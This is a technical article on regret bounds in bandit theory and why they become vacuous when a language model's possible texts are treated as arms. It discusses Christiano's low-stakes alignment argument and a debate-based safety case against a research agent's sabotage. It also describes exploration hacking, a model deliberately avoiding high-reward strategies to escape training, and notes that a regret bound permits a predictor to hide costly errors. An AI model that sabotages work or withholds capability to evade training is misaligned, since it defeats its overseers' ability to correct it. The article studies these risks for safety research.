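# Why K-armed bandit regret bounds become vacuous for text-generating policies

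## A language model as a bandit problem, and why overseers want a regret bound

A multi-armed bandit problem is a mathematical model of repeated choice with partial feedback. On each of T rounds, a learner picks one of K options, called arms, and receives that arm's reward without ever learning what the other arms would have given. The name comes from slot machines, which are also called "one-armed bandits". A gambler facing a row of them has to spend money to find out which pays best, and bandit theory is the study of how much that search must cost.

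Training a language model on graded answers closely resembles a bandit problem. The model writes a text, a person or a program grades it, and a training algorithm adjusts the model. Some AI safety researchers would therefore like to use regret, the central quantity of bandit theory, which is the gap between the learner's total reward and what some standard of comparison would have received over the same rounds. A proof that this gap stays small would amount to a guarantee about a system's behaviour over its whole working life. But when the arms are unrelated, the bounds grow with the number of arms, K, and a language model has an arm for every text it could write.

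### Completions, policies and feedback

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of V tokens. It continues a prompt by assigning a probability to each possible next token, drawing one, adding it to the text and repeating. The whole text it returns is a completion. A policy assigns a probability π(y|x) to every completion y for each prompt x, so a language model is a policy, and training it changes the policy. If every completion has exactly L tokens, there are V^L completions, and treating each one as a separate arm gives a bandit problem with K = V^L. A reward is a number between 0 and 1 that a grader gives to a completion. A round is one choice followed by whatever feedback the learner gets.

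Take a model so limited that K is 3. A help desk uses it to answer customers who have forgotten a password, and it has only three replies: A, a link to the reset page; B, the same link with a warning to check the spam folder; and C, a telephone number. Five customers write in, one per round. Their grades for each reply, had they received it, would be these:

| Reply | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Total |
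|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 4.0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

Suppose the model sends A, B, C, B and B. Its total reward is 0.6 + 0.7 + 0.3 + 0.9 + 0.7 = 3.2. Each customer grades only the reply they received, so the learner sees five of the fifteen grades, which is called bandit feedback. Under full-information feedback, it would see a whole column of the table after each round, including the grades of replies it didn't send. Weather forecasting provides full-information feedback, because once the day arrives, anyone can score every possible forecast, including those nobody issued. Written answers usually don't, because a customer who was sent a telephone number, for example, has no opinion of a link they never saw.

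In *Online guarantees and AI control*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano notes that if a learner can evaluate an option without using it, its regret is typically logarithmic in the number of options. Otherwise it has to try each option, and its regret is typically linear in that number. More precisely, the worst-case regret for K unrelated arms over T rounds is of order √(KT), so the number of rounds needed to bring the average regret below a fixed level still grows in proportion to K. Christiano adds that a learner with a limited ability to evaluate untried options will fall between these extremes.

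Feedback can also be more limited than in a bandit problem. *No-Regret Language Generation* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2026) studies a generator that sees valid strings from an unknown language and must produce new ones, but is never told whether its output was valid.

### Regret, and what a bound on it asserts

Write y_t for the completion that the learner produces in round t, r_t(y) for the reward that completion y would earn in that round, and y* for the single completion with the highest total. Then the regret after T rounds is

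R(T) = Σ r_t(y*) − Σ r_t(y_t), with both sums running over t = 1, …, T.

In the help-desk example, y* is reply B and the regret is 4.0 − 3.2 = 0.8. The learner could not have worked this out, because it never observed the reward B would have earned in rounds 1 and 3.

The fixed choice y* is the comparator. When prompts vary from round to round, no single completion is a sensible standard, so a policy π* replaces y*, and the first sum adds up the average reward of completions drawn from π*. The regret depends heavily on the comparator. Measured against reply C, the same help-desk model has a regret of −1.2, which is excellent but uninformative. Li and colleagues need a different standard because their generator may face examples that fit no candidate language. For each candidate, they count the generated strings that fall outside it, subtract the number of examples that fall outside it, and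 require this difference to stay small for every candidate at once.

An upper bound on regret is a claim about one algorithm: on every problem in some class, its expected regret after T rounds is at most a stated amount. A lower bound is a claim about all algorithms. Whichever one a designer picks, some problem in the class will cost it at least the stated amount. The minimax regret is the value at which the best possible upper bound and the best possible lower bound meet:

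R*(T) = min over algorithms of [ max over problems of expected R(T) ].

For a lower bound, the designer chooses the algorithm first, and an adversary then chooses the problem on which it does worst. So the bound does not show that any particular deployment will do badly. An algorithm that always sends reply B has zero regret on problems where B is best, but it has no guarantee on any others.

With rewards between 0 and 1, regret over T rounds cannot exceed T against any comparator. An upper bound of T or more is therefore vacuous, because it holds even for a model that writes gibberish. Useful bounds grow more slowly than T, so the average regret they allow per round shrinks towards zero. A bound of √T allows a regret of 100 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round, and 1,000 over a million rounds, or 0.001 per round.

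It matters that such bounds hold at a definite T, because a guarantee of eventual success can guarantee nothing at any finite time. Li and colleagues give an example using the class of all languages that contain every string except some finite set. There is a generator that eventually stops making mistakes, whichever language in the class is the true one. Yet for any T, some language in the class fits everything the generator has seen and excludes all T of its outputs, so every output up to that point may be wrong.

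### Why an overseer would want one

The more familiar guarantee in machine learning covers a model that has finished training. If developers train it on enough data, it will do nearly as well on fresh data from the same source as the best model in some comparison class. Christiano, in *Online guarantees and AI control*, calls this the batch guarantee and finds it more or less impossible to use rigorously in a realistic setting, because the inputs a system meets in use usually differ from those it met in training. An online guarantee, typically stated as a regret bound, holds for any sequence of inputs. The model's total performance must come close to that of the best model in the comparison class even if customers change their habits or somebody searches for prompts on which the model fails.

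A regret bound limits only the total, though. Christiano imagines a predictor that matches human performance overall and also predicts some trivial detail that looks random to people. It could use its gains on that detail to offset errors on important predictions, and its regret against human predictors would stay low throughout. He calls this behaviour very unnatural, but the guarantee permits it. He proposes adding simple modifications of the predictor itself to the comparison class, such as one that hands the important decisions to a human. The gains on the trivial detail no longer help against that comparator. He calls this approach unsatisfying, "to say the least". The example shows that a small regret does not guarantee a small amount of harm.

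### The low-stakes setting

Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, made this general goal specific. He calls a situation low-stakes if nobody cares much about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour matters over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This condition is demanding. Among other things, it requires that all existing AI systems be unable to corrupt the training process quickly or to seize resources from people. Disaster is still possible when the condition holds. Christiano describes a world with so many safeguards that every large change takes thousands of small steps, but where things can still get worse because people do not understand the steps.

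The formal version runs as follows. A system receives inputs and produces outputs over T steps. Let U_t(y) be the expected utility if its overseers intervene to make it output y at step t and it behaves in an aligned way, as they would want, at every later step. Two quantities then describe the situation:

- ρ is a bound on the largest difference U_t(y) − U_t(y′) that one decision can make.
- k is the retraining delay: by the time the system makes decision t + k, its developers can have trained it on all the data up to step t.

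The target is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would achieve, where ρ is the most that one bad decision can cost, k is the delay measured in decisions, and T is the number of decisions. If the constant hidden by the O is 1, ρ is £100, k is 50 and T is one million, the permitted shortfall is 100 × 50 × 1,000, or £5 million, against a worst case of £100 million. Over only 2,500 decisions, the permitted shortfall and the worst case are both £250,000, so the bound is vacuous. In general, with the constant at 1, the bound is informative only when T exceeds k².

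The reason for expecting anything of this form is a short argument, which Christiano gives for k = 1. Start from a history in which every output is aligned, and replace the aligned outputs by the model's real ones, one step at a time from the beginning. Let y*_t be the aligned model's output at step t and y_t the real one. Each replacement changes the total utility by exactly U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t), because U_t already assumes aligned behaviour afterwards. Adding the changes gives

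utility of aligned decisions throughout − actual utility = Σ [ U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t) ].

The right-hand side is the regret relative to the aligned model, with U_t as the reward. U_t includes any long-run consequences of a decision, so a problem about a changing world can look like a series of separate rounds.

The remaining step is to find an algorithm with small regret. Christiano proposes stochastic gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. It repeatedly shifts a model's parameters in the direction that lowers an estimate of its loss, computed here from outputs sampled from the model. If the loss is convex (roughly, its graph is a single bowl in which every downhill path leads to the bottom) and the comparator is fixed, gradient descent has a regret bound of the required form. But Christiano notes that the loss for neural networks is "obviously not convex", so the proof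 does not apply to them.

He replies that where gradient descent fails to find the best model, it hurts the aligned and unaligned models alike, so perhaps the right comparator is the best model that training can find. He adds that any satisfactory alignment method already has to explain why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, and that this is more or less the explanation the regret argument lacks. This seems fair as a heuristic, which is how he offers it, but it gets the bound by comparing the learner to a weaker model. If good completions exist and training never finds them, the best learnable model does not produce them either, so the learner may have no regret and still perform badly.

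The argument also assumes that the overseers can compute the reward U_t exactly, which nobody can do, because the best decision may depend on facts that emerge only years later. Christiano would settle for doing as well as the aligned model in subjective expectation. Finding even a usable substitute for U_t is a separate research problem, and the most detailed attempt to fit one into the low-stakes argument relies on debate.

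### A safety case built on the target

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, outlines one for an AI agent that does AI research inside a company. The danger it addresses is sabotage, such as false results. The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. It runs for a fixed period of perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and then the developers reset the datacentre.

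The reward comes from debate: two AI systems argue over whether an answer is right, a human judge or a simulation of one decides who won, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that honesty wins when both sides play as well as they can. In an equilibrium of this game neither debater could do better by changing its policy. The safety case then needs four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
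2. In any such equilibrium the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment the error rate does not drift past ε, a slightly larger fraction, because training continues.
4. A system with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

Christiano's argument applies to continued training. While the system is in use, debate assesses every answer and action, and the developers retrain the system every k steps. For the claim about outcomes, Buhl and colleagues make the worst-case assumption about each remaining error. They suppose that effective sabotage takes at least Z bad actions, so the developer has to show that an agent with error rate ε will not take that many in one run. They point out that this argument fails if separate runs can coordinate.

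A footnote gives the continuous version of the claim as a regret bound of O(ρk√T + ρε′T). The second term deserves more attention than a footnote because it is linear in T. Debate supplies an imperfect objective, and retraining on it does not remove the errors it rewards. With a delay k of 50 decisions and ε′ at 1 per cent, the second term overtakes the first after 25 million decisions, and the average loss per decision then settles near ρε′ instead of falling towards zero. The bound is still informative if ε′ is small, but it no longer guarantees that the average shortfall becomes negligible over a long enough deployment.

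The larger hole is in the claim about training. According to UK AISI's forum summary of the sketch, the hope is that a good objective and exploration guarantees together give an error bound at deployment, which can then be used to prove regret bounds for online training. An exploration guarantee is evidence that the model is not forgoing high reward from strategies it has left untried. The researchers' main worry is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids certain high-reward strategies so that training will not reinforce them. One idea for detecting this is to freeze one debater and keep training its opponent. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, it was probably not holding much back. However, the researchers do not know how to get a robust guarantee, and they call this "a major gap" in the sketch.

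The gap can matter even if the model is not scheming. Under bandit feedback, the learner receives no grade for a completion that the policy never produces, and it cannot tell whether the model withheld that completion on purpose or merely gave it a minute probability. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) observe in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that most algorithms with formal regret guarantees essentially rely on trying all possible behaviours. They object that some errors are irrecoverable, so their own learner asks a mentor for help instead. When the arms are texts, there are too many to try even if every error were harmless. The same difficulty affects the evidence that Buhl and colleagues offer for the tractability of their equilibrium. Algorithms can find equilibria of a certain type of two-player game in linear time, but only if the game can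 be written out as a table of strategies, and Buhl and colleagues concede that theirs cannot.

### What later work has added

UK AISI's later material leaves these problems open. Its *Learning Theory*, a page of research questions from August 2025, says online training provides an "average-case regret bound", which still allows single errors, and asks how to hold the error rate at ε during deployment. Its *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* still asks whether exploration hacking happens in practice and how to prevent it. Its alignment agenda of May 2025 says learning theory can show when training gets near the optimum "but only if everything is convex", and Christiano's proof had stopped at the same point four years earlier.

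*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct reply. It argues that the theory of debate has mostly analysed debaters who already know how the judge decides, and has largely ignored how a model would learn to debate. In its version, the debaters know only that the judge belongs to some class of possible judges. In each round they propose a yes-or-no answer to a new question, argue about it and receive one verdict, but they never see the true answer. For some instances of this problem, debaters who cooperate learn after a constant number of mistakes, while debaters who play against each other cannot learn at all.

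Lechner and colleagues' result on fallible judges suggests that ε′ could be several times larger than the judge's own error rate. For any constant d greater than 1, there are problems on which the best deterministic learner makes d mistakes with a reliable judge, but every learner makes at least on the order of d × m mistakes if the judge errs in m rounds. In ordinary online learning, the same m errors would add about m mistakes plus lower-order terms. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors of judgement to average out in training and worry about systematic ones, whereas Lechner and colleagues allow the errors to fall anywhere. The latter result is therefore about bad cases, and it may not carry over from yes-or-no questions to research papers.

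This leaves open how a learner copes with the number of things it could write. In *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, a talk about the institute's plans, Pfau describes natural language and code as "a very large action space" and says this would make one otherwise appealing training method intractable. Lechner and colleagues mention two earlier analyses of debate, by Chen and colleagues and by Buzaglo and colleagues, that obtain efficient strategies with vanishing average regret even though there are too many arguments to enumerate. Those analyses remove K from the problem by giving the debaters an optimisation oracle, a device that solves the search for a good argument on request.

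Christiano's target regret bound involves no oracle. It depends on the stakes ρ, the delay k and the number of decisions T, but not on the number of arms K. In the worst case, however, the regret of any bandit algorithm on K unrelated arms must grow with √K. The target can therefore be met only if a language model's completions are related arms, if its overseers see more than one grade per round, or if regret is measured against something less than the best completion.

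## The lower bound for K arms and how it is proved

The √(KT) lower bound has two standard forms, which make different assumptions about the rewards. One holds for every T, and the other has a proof short enough to give in full.

### Two forms of the theorem

Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002), in *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proved the form that fits rewards between 0 and 1. For any K of at least 2 and any T, there is a random way of assigning rewards on which every algorithm has an expected regret of at least

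(1/20) × min{√(KT), T}.

The two terms are equal when T = K. The bound is √(KT)/20 when there are more rounds than arms, and T/20 when there are fewer. Auer and colleagues point out that no algorithm can have a regret bound that grows more slowly than T and depends on K only through its logarithm, such as T^α(ln K)^β for some α below 1. If K equals T, the lower bound is T/20, which exceeds T^α(ln T)^β for large enough T, whatever β is.

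The form with the simpler proof comes from a textbook, Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Bandit Algorithms*. Here each arm has a fixed mean between 0 and 1, and its reward in each round is that mean plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. If T is at least K − 1, then for any algorithm there is a choice of means that gives it an expected regret of at least

(1/27) × √((K − 1)T).

The noise can push single rewards below 0 or above 1, so this problem differs slightly from the one Auer and colleagues study, but the difference affects only the constant. Koehler (2026), in *Information-theoretic lower bounds*, uses nearly the same argument with rewards that are always 0 or 1 and also gets a bound of order √(KT).

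With 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 15.8 for rewards between 0 and 1 and 11.1 for Gaussian rewards, a negligible regret of between 0.001 and 0.002 per round. The theorem becomes an obstacle only because of how the bound grows with K, and the proof shows where that growth comes from.

### The proof, step by step

The proof turns a bandit problem into a statistical test. Lattimore and Szepesvári look for two problems that meet conflicting requirements. Behaviour that is good on one must be bad on the other, but the data from the two must look almost the same. An algorithm that cannot tell which problem it faces will then do badly on at least one of them.

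The proof considers any fixed algorithm in two worlds. In World 1, arm 1 has mean Δ and every other arm has mean 0, so each round spent on another arm adds Δ to the regret. Let N_i be the number of times the algorithm tries arm i in T rounds. There are K − 1 arms besides arm 1, so at least one arm i among them has E[N_i] ≤ T/(K − 1). World 2 is identical except that one such arm i has mean 2Δ. Arm i is now the best arm, and each round spent on arm 1 adds Δ to the regret.

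This step requires the arms to be unrelated. The proof raises the mean of arm i and leaves the others unchanged. If a high reward for one arm implied high rewards for similar arms, World 2 would have to differ from World 1 in many arms, and the algorithm could detect the difference without trying arm i.

**The cost of confusing them.** Let A be the event that the algorithm gives arm 1 at most half of the rounds. If A happens in World 1, the regret is at least TΔ/2, because at least T/2 rounds went to arms that are worse by Δ. If A fails to happen in World 2, the regret is again at least TΔ/2, because more than T/2 rounds went to arm 1. Write R₁ and R₂ for the expected regrets in the two worlds, and P₁ and P₂ for probabilities in them. Then

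R₁ + R₂ ≥ (TΔ/2) × [P₁(A) + P₂(not A)].

To keep regret low in both worlds, the algorithm has to make A rare in World 1 and nearly certain in World 2, which in effect requires it to distinguish the two worlds.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how easy it is to distinguish data from one source from data from another. To compute it, we average the logarithm of how many times more probable the data are in World 1 than in World 2, using data generated in World 1. The result is zero if both worlds generate data with the same probabilities, and it grows as those probabilities diverge. Koehler describes it as the extra message length that results from encoding World 1's data with a code designed for World 2.

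The data here are the complete record of a run, meaning the arm tried in each round and the reward it gave. The probability of a record is a product with two factors for each round. One is the probability that the algorithm picks that arm, given the record so far, and the other is the probability that the arm gives that reward. The algorithm's factor is the same in both worlds, because the same algorithm is responding to the same record, so it cancels from the ratio. The reward factor cancels too, except in rounds where the algorithm tried arm i. What remains is the divergence decomposition:

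KL = E₁[N_i] × (KL for a single reward from arm i).

For two Gaussians with variance 1, the divergence is half the squared difference between their means, which here is (2Δ)²/2 = 2Δ². Since E₁[N_i] is at most T/(K − 1), the divergence between the two records is at most 2Δ²T/(K − 1).

The proof depends on taking the expectation E₁ in World 1. In World 2 the algorithm might well try arm i thousands of times, but only once it has evidence that the arm is good. An algorithm that rarely tries arm i when that arm is poor has few chances to get that evidence.

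**From similar data to unavoidable error.** The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality says that for any event A,

P₁(A) + P₂(not A) ≥ ½ e^(−KL).

In words, if the divergence is small, no rule for guessing the world from the data can have a small chance of error in both worlds. To prove this, let p and q be the probabilities of a record in Worlds 1 and 2. For each record, the left-hand side includes either p or q, so it is at least the sum of min(p, q) over all records. Since pq = min(p, q) × max(p, q), and the sum of max(p, q) is at most 2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives (Σ√(pq))² ≤ 2 Σ min(p, q). Σ√(pq) is also the average of √(q/p) over World 1's data, so by Jensen's inequality (the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average), it is at least e^(−KL/2). Squaring this bound and dividing by 2 gives the result.

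**The choice of Δ.** Putting the pieces together,

R₁ + R₂ ≥ (TΔ/4) × exp(−2Δ²T/(K − 1)).

Increasing Δ adds more regret per mistake but makes mistakes easier to avoid. To balance these two effects, Lattimore and Szepesvári take Δ = √((K − 1)/(4T)), which makes the exponent −1/2. The sum of the two regrets is then at least e^(−1/2)√((K − 1)T)/8. The larger regret is at least half of that, or about √((K − 1)T)/26.4, and rounding the constant down to 1/27 completes the proof.

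With 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, Δ is 0.015, and the neglected arm gets at most about 1,111 tries on average. The mean of 1,111 rewards with variance 1 has a standard error of 0.03, which equals 2Δ, the improvement the algorithm would have to detect. The choice of Δ always makes this improvement equal to one standard error at T/(K − 1) tries. With more arms, the neglected arm gets fewer tries, so a larger improvement can go undetected. The loss per round therefore grows in proportion to √((K − 1)/T), which is the source of the √K in the bound.

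The constant 1/27 can be improved. *Multi-arm bandits* (Chi, 2023), a set of lecture slides with the same proof, leaves it as e^(−1/2)/16 and also lists Pinsker's inequality, which implies that P₁(A) + P₂(not A) is at least 1 − √(KL/2). At a divergence of 1/2, this lower bound is 0.5, compared with 0.30 from Bretagnolle–Huber, so using Pinsker's inequality improves the constant to 1/16. However, Pinsker's bound is negative, and so vacuous, once the divergence exceeds 2, while the Bretagnolle–Huber bound stays positive for any finite divergence.

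In Koehler's version for rewards of 0 or 1, every arm starts with a 1/2 probability of reward 1, and the proof then raises that probability to 1/2 + ε for one rarely tried arm, with ε = √(K/(32T)). For K of at least 8, this gives a constant of about 1/81. Gopalan and John (2014), in *Online Prediction & Learning*, average the regret over every possible position of the best arm instead of picking out a rarely tried one. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so the regret for some position must be at least as large as the average. This approach gives one random problem that is hard for all algorithms, as in the theorem of Auer and colleagues, whereas Lattimore and Szepesvári's pair of worlds depends on the algorithm.

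### Fewer rounds than arms

The proof uses the condition that T is at least K − 1 only to keep the means from exceeding 1. One of the means is 2Δ, so Δ = √((K − 1)/(4T)) must be at most 1/2, which requires T to be at least K − 1.

When T is smaller, we keep Δ at 1/2. The divergence is then at most T/(2(K − 1)), which is below 1/2, so the exponential factor is at least e^(−1/2). The larger of the two regrets is therefore at least e^(−1/2)T/16, which is more than T/27. This bound is linear in T, so the average regret per round does not fall as the rounds go by. The bound no longer contains K because the algorithm already has more arms than it can try.

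Even T/27 is a large understatement. An exercise in Lattimore and Szepesvári asks the reader to show that when T is below K, some problem costs at least

T(2K − T − 1)/(2K),

which is never less than T/2. A problem without any noise leads to the same formula. Suppose that one arm always pays 1, all the others always pay 0, and the position of the good arm is random. The learner can do no better than try a new arm in each round until it finds the good one. It finds it in round t with probability 1/K, having lost t − 1 by then, and with probability 1 − T/K it never finds it and loses T. Adding these up gives the formula. With 10,000 arms and 1,000 rounds, the expected regret is 950 out of a possible 1,000.

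When there are fewer rounds than arms, every algorithm therefore has worst-case regret of at least T/2. If K is much larger than T, the worst-case regret is close to T, so any upper bound on it is vacuous or nearly so, however sharp the analysis.

### Matching algorithms, and the price of partial feedback

An upper bound of the same order would show that the lower bound is tight up to a constant factor. We can start with the easier problem, which has full-information feedback, and compare it with the bandit problem to see how much partial feedback increases regret.

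Hedge, due to Freund and Schapire, is a standard algorithm for full information. It gives each arm the weight e^(ηG), where G is the arm's total reward so far and η is a positive learning rate, and it picks arms with probability proportional to their weights. The sum of the weights, W, starts at K, and after T rounds it is at least the weight of the best arm, e^(ηG*), where G* is that arm's total reward. So ln W has risen by at least ηG* − ln K.

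The rise also has an upper limit. In each round, W is multiplied by the average of e^(ηx), where x is an arm's reward and the average uses the algorithm's own probabilities. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for quantities between 0 and 1, says that the logarithm of this average is at most η times the average reward plus η²/8. Over T rounds, then, ln W rises by at most η times Hedge's expected total reward, plus η²T/8. Combining the two limits and dividing by η gives

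regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8,

and setting η = √(8 ln K/T) turns this into √(T ln K/2). No algorithm can improve on the order of this bound. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2016) gives the minimax regret as of order √(T ln K) with full information and √(TK) with bandit feedback.

Exp3, the algorithm of Auer and colleagues, is a variant of Hedge for bandit feedback. It receives only one reward per round, so it has to estimate the rest. Its estimate for the chosen arm is the reward received divided by the probability of choosing that arm, and its estimate for every other arm is 0. If an arm's reward is 0.7 and the algorithm picks it with probability 0.1, the estimate is 7 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, which averages to 0.7. In a small fraction of rounds, Exp3 also picks an arm uniformly at random, so that a few bad early results do not permanently rule out a good arm.

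These estimates are right on average but very noisy, and the noise is where K comes in. The second term of Hedge's bound depends on the average squared reward under the algorithm's probabilities, which cannot exceed 1. With Exp3's estimates, dividing by small probabilities inflates the squares, and each arm can contribute up to 1 in expectation, for a total of up to K. In the notation used for Hedge, the bound becomes

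regret ≤ (ln K)/η + (e − 1)ηKT,

and the best choice of η gives at most 2.63√(KT ln K). The comparator, the range of the rewards and the basic algorithm are the same as for Hedge. Only the feedback has changed, and it has put a factor of K in front of T.

Exp3's bound is still larger than the lower bound by a factor of order √(ln K), and Auer and colleagues left closing that gap as an open problem. Audibert and Bubeck, in *Minimax policies for adversarial and stochastic bandits* (2009), closed it with two algorithms. MOSS is for stochastic problems, in which each arm draws its rewards from a fixed distribution. It scores each arm by its average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, and always tries the arm with the highest score. An arm's bonus shrinks each time it is tried and reaches zero after T/K tries, an equal share of the rounds. The regret of MOSS is at most 49√(KT). The other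 algorithm, INF, achieves regret of order √(KT) in adversarial problems, where the rewards may follow any pattern. The lower bound holds for stochastic problems and therefore for adversarial ones, so the order √(KT) is exact for both.

The constants are another matter. For 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, the bounds are:

| Bound | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, Gaussian rewards (Lattimore and Szepesvári) | √((K − 1)T)/27 | 11 |
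| Lower bound, rewards in [0, 1] (Auer and colleagues) | √(KT)/20 | 16 |
| Upper bound, full information (Hedge) | √(T ln K/2) | 107 |
| Upper bound, Exp3 (Auer and colleagues) | 2.63√(KT ln K) | 1,262 |
| Upper bound, MOSS with careful tuning (Audibert and Bubeck, stated without proof) | 5.7√(KT) | 1,802 |
| Upper bound, MOSS as proved (Audibert and Bubeck) | 49√(KT) | 15,495 |

The proved bound for MOSS is larger than the number of rounds here, and it stays vacuous until T exceeds about 2,400 times K. It has no logarithmic factor, so it grows more slowly than Exp3's bound, but because of its constant of 49 it is smaller only when K exceeds about 10^150. Exp3's bound becomes informative much earlier, after about 160 rounds with 10 arms.

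The table also shows that for 10 arms these bounds do not prove that partial feedback hurts, because the full-information guarantee of 107 is above the bandit lower bound of 16. With the constant of 1/20, the lower bound exceeds the full-information guarantee once K passes roughly 1,500, provided T is at least K, and the gap then grows quickly. With a million arms and 10,000 rounds, a learner with full information has a regret of at most 263 on every problem, while a learner with bandit feedback has an expected regret of at least 9,950 on some problem.

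These bounds quantify Christiano's contrast between options that a learner can evaluate without using them and options that it cannot. To guarantee an average regret of 0.01 per round, Hedge needs 5,000 × ln K rounds, or about 69,000 for a million arms. Under bandit feedback, the lower bound implies that every algorithm needs at least 25 × K rounds for the same guarantee, or 25 million in this case.

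### Favourable conditions that do not remove K

A deployment may be much easier than the worst case, and many textbooks quote regret bounds that grow only with ln T. Audibert and Bubeck give one for UCB1, an algorithm that always tries the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. Its regret is at most 10 ln T times the sum of 1/Δ_i over the inferior arms, where Δ_i is how far arm i falls short of the best. With 10 arms, 10,000 rounds and gaps of 0.5, this bound is 1,658. With gaps of 0.015, the value in the lower-bound proof, it is more than 55,000 and is vacuous. This is compatible with the minimax theorem because a logarithmic bound fixes the gaps and then lets T grow, whereas the minimax theorem fixes T and then takes the gaps that make regret largest. The logarithmic bound is also a sum over arms, so it grows with K even when the gaps are large.

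The lower bound is smaller when the best arm is nearly perfect, but it still grows as √K. *Refined Lower Bounds for Adversarial Bandits* (Gerchinovitz and Lattimore, 2016) shows this using losses, where a loss is 1 minus the reward. If the best arm's average loss is at most α, the worst-case regret is at least √(αTK)/27, for values of α up to 1/2 that are not too close to zero. An α of 0.01, for example, makes the factor √α equal to 0.1. The best upper bounds the paper cites for this case also contain a term of order K ln(KT), which does not shrink as the best arm improves.

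All the bounds so far concern expected regret, which can be small even when some runs go badly. Auer and colleagues note that Exp3's results vary so much that its regret in a single run might reach the order of T^(3/4), and they modify the algorithm to prevent this. Gerchinovitz and Lattimore show a limit to what such modifications can achieve. For any δ below 1/4 and a large enough T, every algorithm has some sequence of losses on which its regret exceeds √((K − 1)T ln(1/(4δ)))/27 with probability at least δ/2. An overseer who wants a guarantee that holds in all but a tiny fraction of deployments therefore has to accept a somewhat larger bound, which still contains √K.

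Their most surprising result concerns problems in which one arm is the best in every round. The help-desk example is not such a problem, because reply B was best overall but lost to reply C in round 2. These problems are much easier with full information, where some algorithms have regret of order ln K, however many rounds there are. With bandit feedback, Gerchinovitz and Lattimore prove a worst-case regret of at least √(T(K − 1))/504 once T is at least 32(K − 1) ln 14, or about 760 rounds for 10 arms. They add that a more direct analysis improves this bound to √(TK)/30. So with bandit feedback, the guarantee that one arm is always best changes the worst-case regret by at most a constant factor.

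In the construction used for the lower bound, a single random shock moves the losses of all the arms up or down together in each round. One arm has a small fixed advantage, and a hidden arm has twice that advantage. With 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, the shocks have a standard deviation of about 0.21, while the smaller advantage is about 0.003. A learner that sees every arm's loss can subtract one from another, which removes the shock and reveals the order of the arms in the first round. A learner that sees only the loss of the arm it chose cannot tell whether a low loss came from the arm or the shock, so it has to average out the shocks over many tries of each arm.

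## What happens when the arms are all possible texts

All the bandit guarantees so far need more rounds than arms. A language model's developers cannot meet that requirement, because each possible completion is an arm, and there are more possible replies of even two tokens than they could ever grade. This makes the K-armed bounds vacuous, though people use that word in several senses.

### What "vacuous" does and does not mean

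In the sense used so far, an upper bound on regret is vacuous if it is T or more. Being vacuous is a property of a particular theorem's bound, and sometimes the only cause is a loose proof. With 10 arms and 10,000 rounds, for example, the proved bound for MOSS is vacuous, but the bound for Exp3 is not.

When the number of rounds T is smaller than the number of arms, every algorithm has regret of at least T/2 on some reward function. No sharper proof or better algorithm can therefore provide a useful guarantee that covers every reward function.

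Neither claim implies that a given model will do badly on a given task. The lower bound comes from a reward function that gives a reward for only one completion, and few real tasks are like that. For example, customers who have forgotten a password would accept a huge number of differently worded replies. If a model satisfies 95 per cent of these customers, its average regret is at most 0.05 against any comparator. An overseer can know this only by measuring it, though, and the measurement covers only the customers in the sample. A regret bound was appealing because it would also cover later customers, but the K-armed theorem allows any loss on them.

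### How many texts there are

GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For texts of 100 tokens, about a short paragraph, K is 50,257^100, or about 10^470. Suppose developers collect a billion graded outputs, all for the same prompt. The table gives the average regret per round that every bandit algorithm must incur on some reward function, and the average regret that Hedge guarantees with full information.

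| Tokens | Completions (K) | Bandit feedback: at least | Full information: at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,257 | 0.0004 | 0.00007 |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^9 | 0.80 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 1.3 × 10^14 | 0.999996 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 10^470 | 1, to within 10^−461 | 0.0007 |

For one-token replies, Exp3's bound guarantees an average regret of at most 0.06. With two tokens, the number of possible replies, K, exceeds the number of rounds, T, and even the best possible guarantee allows the learner to lose at least 80 per cent of the available reward. With 100 tokens, Exp3's bound would become informative only after about 10^474 rounds.

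The last column barely changes because Hedge's bound depends on ln K, which is L × ln V. Doubling the length of the text squares K but only doubles ln K, which is about 1,080 at 100 tokens. Nobody could run Hedge on this problem, since it would need 10^470 grades per round and a separate weight for every text. But the calculation shows that the bound becomes vacuous because the learner gets only one grade per round for that many texts, not because of the number of texts alone.

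Four changes to the problem look as if they might avoid this result: ignoring implausible texts, choosing one token at a time, grading more samples, and varying the prompts.

### Counting only plausible text

Almost all of the 10^470 completions are gibberish that no trained model would write. If a model has b plausible choices for each token on average, the number of plausible completions is only b^L. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, call b the branching factor and calculate it from entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the model's output is. They divide the entropy of a whole completion by its length, then raise e to the result. A branching factor of 6 means that, on average, the next token is as hard to predict as the roll of a fair die.

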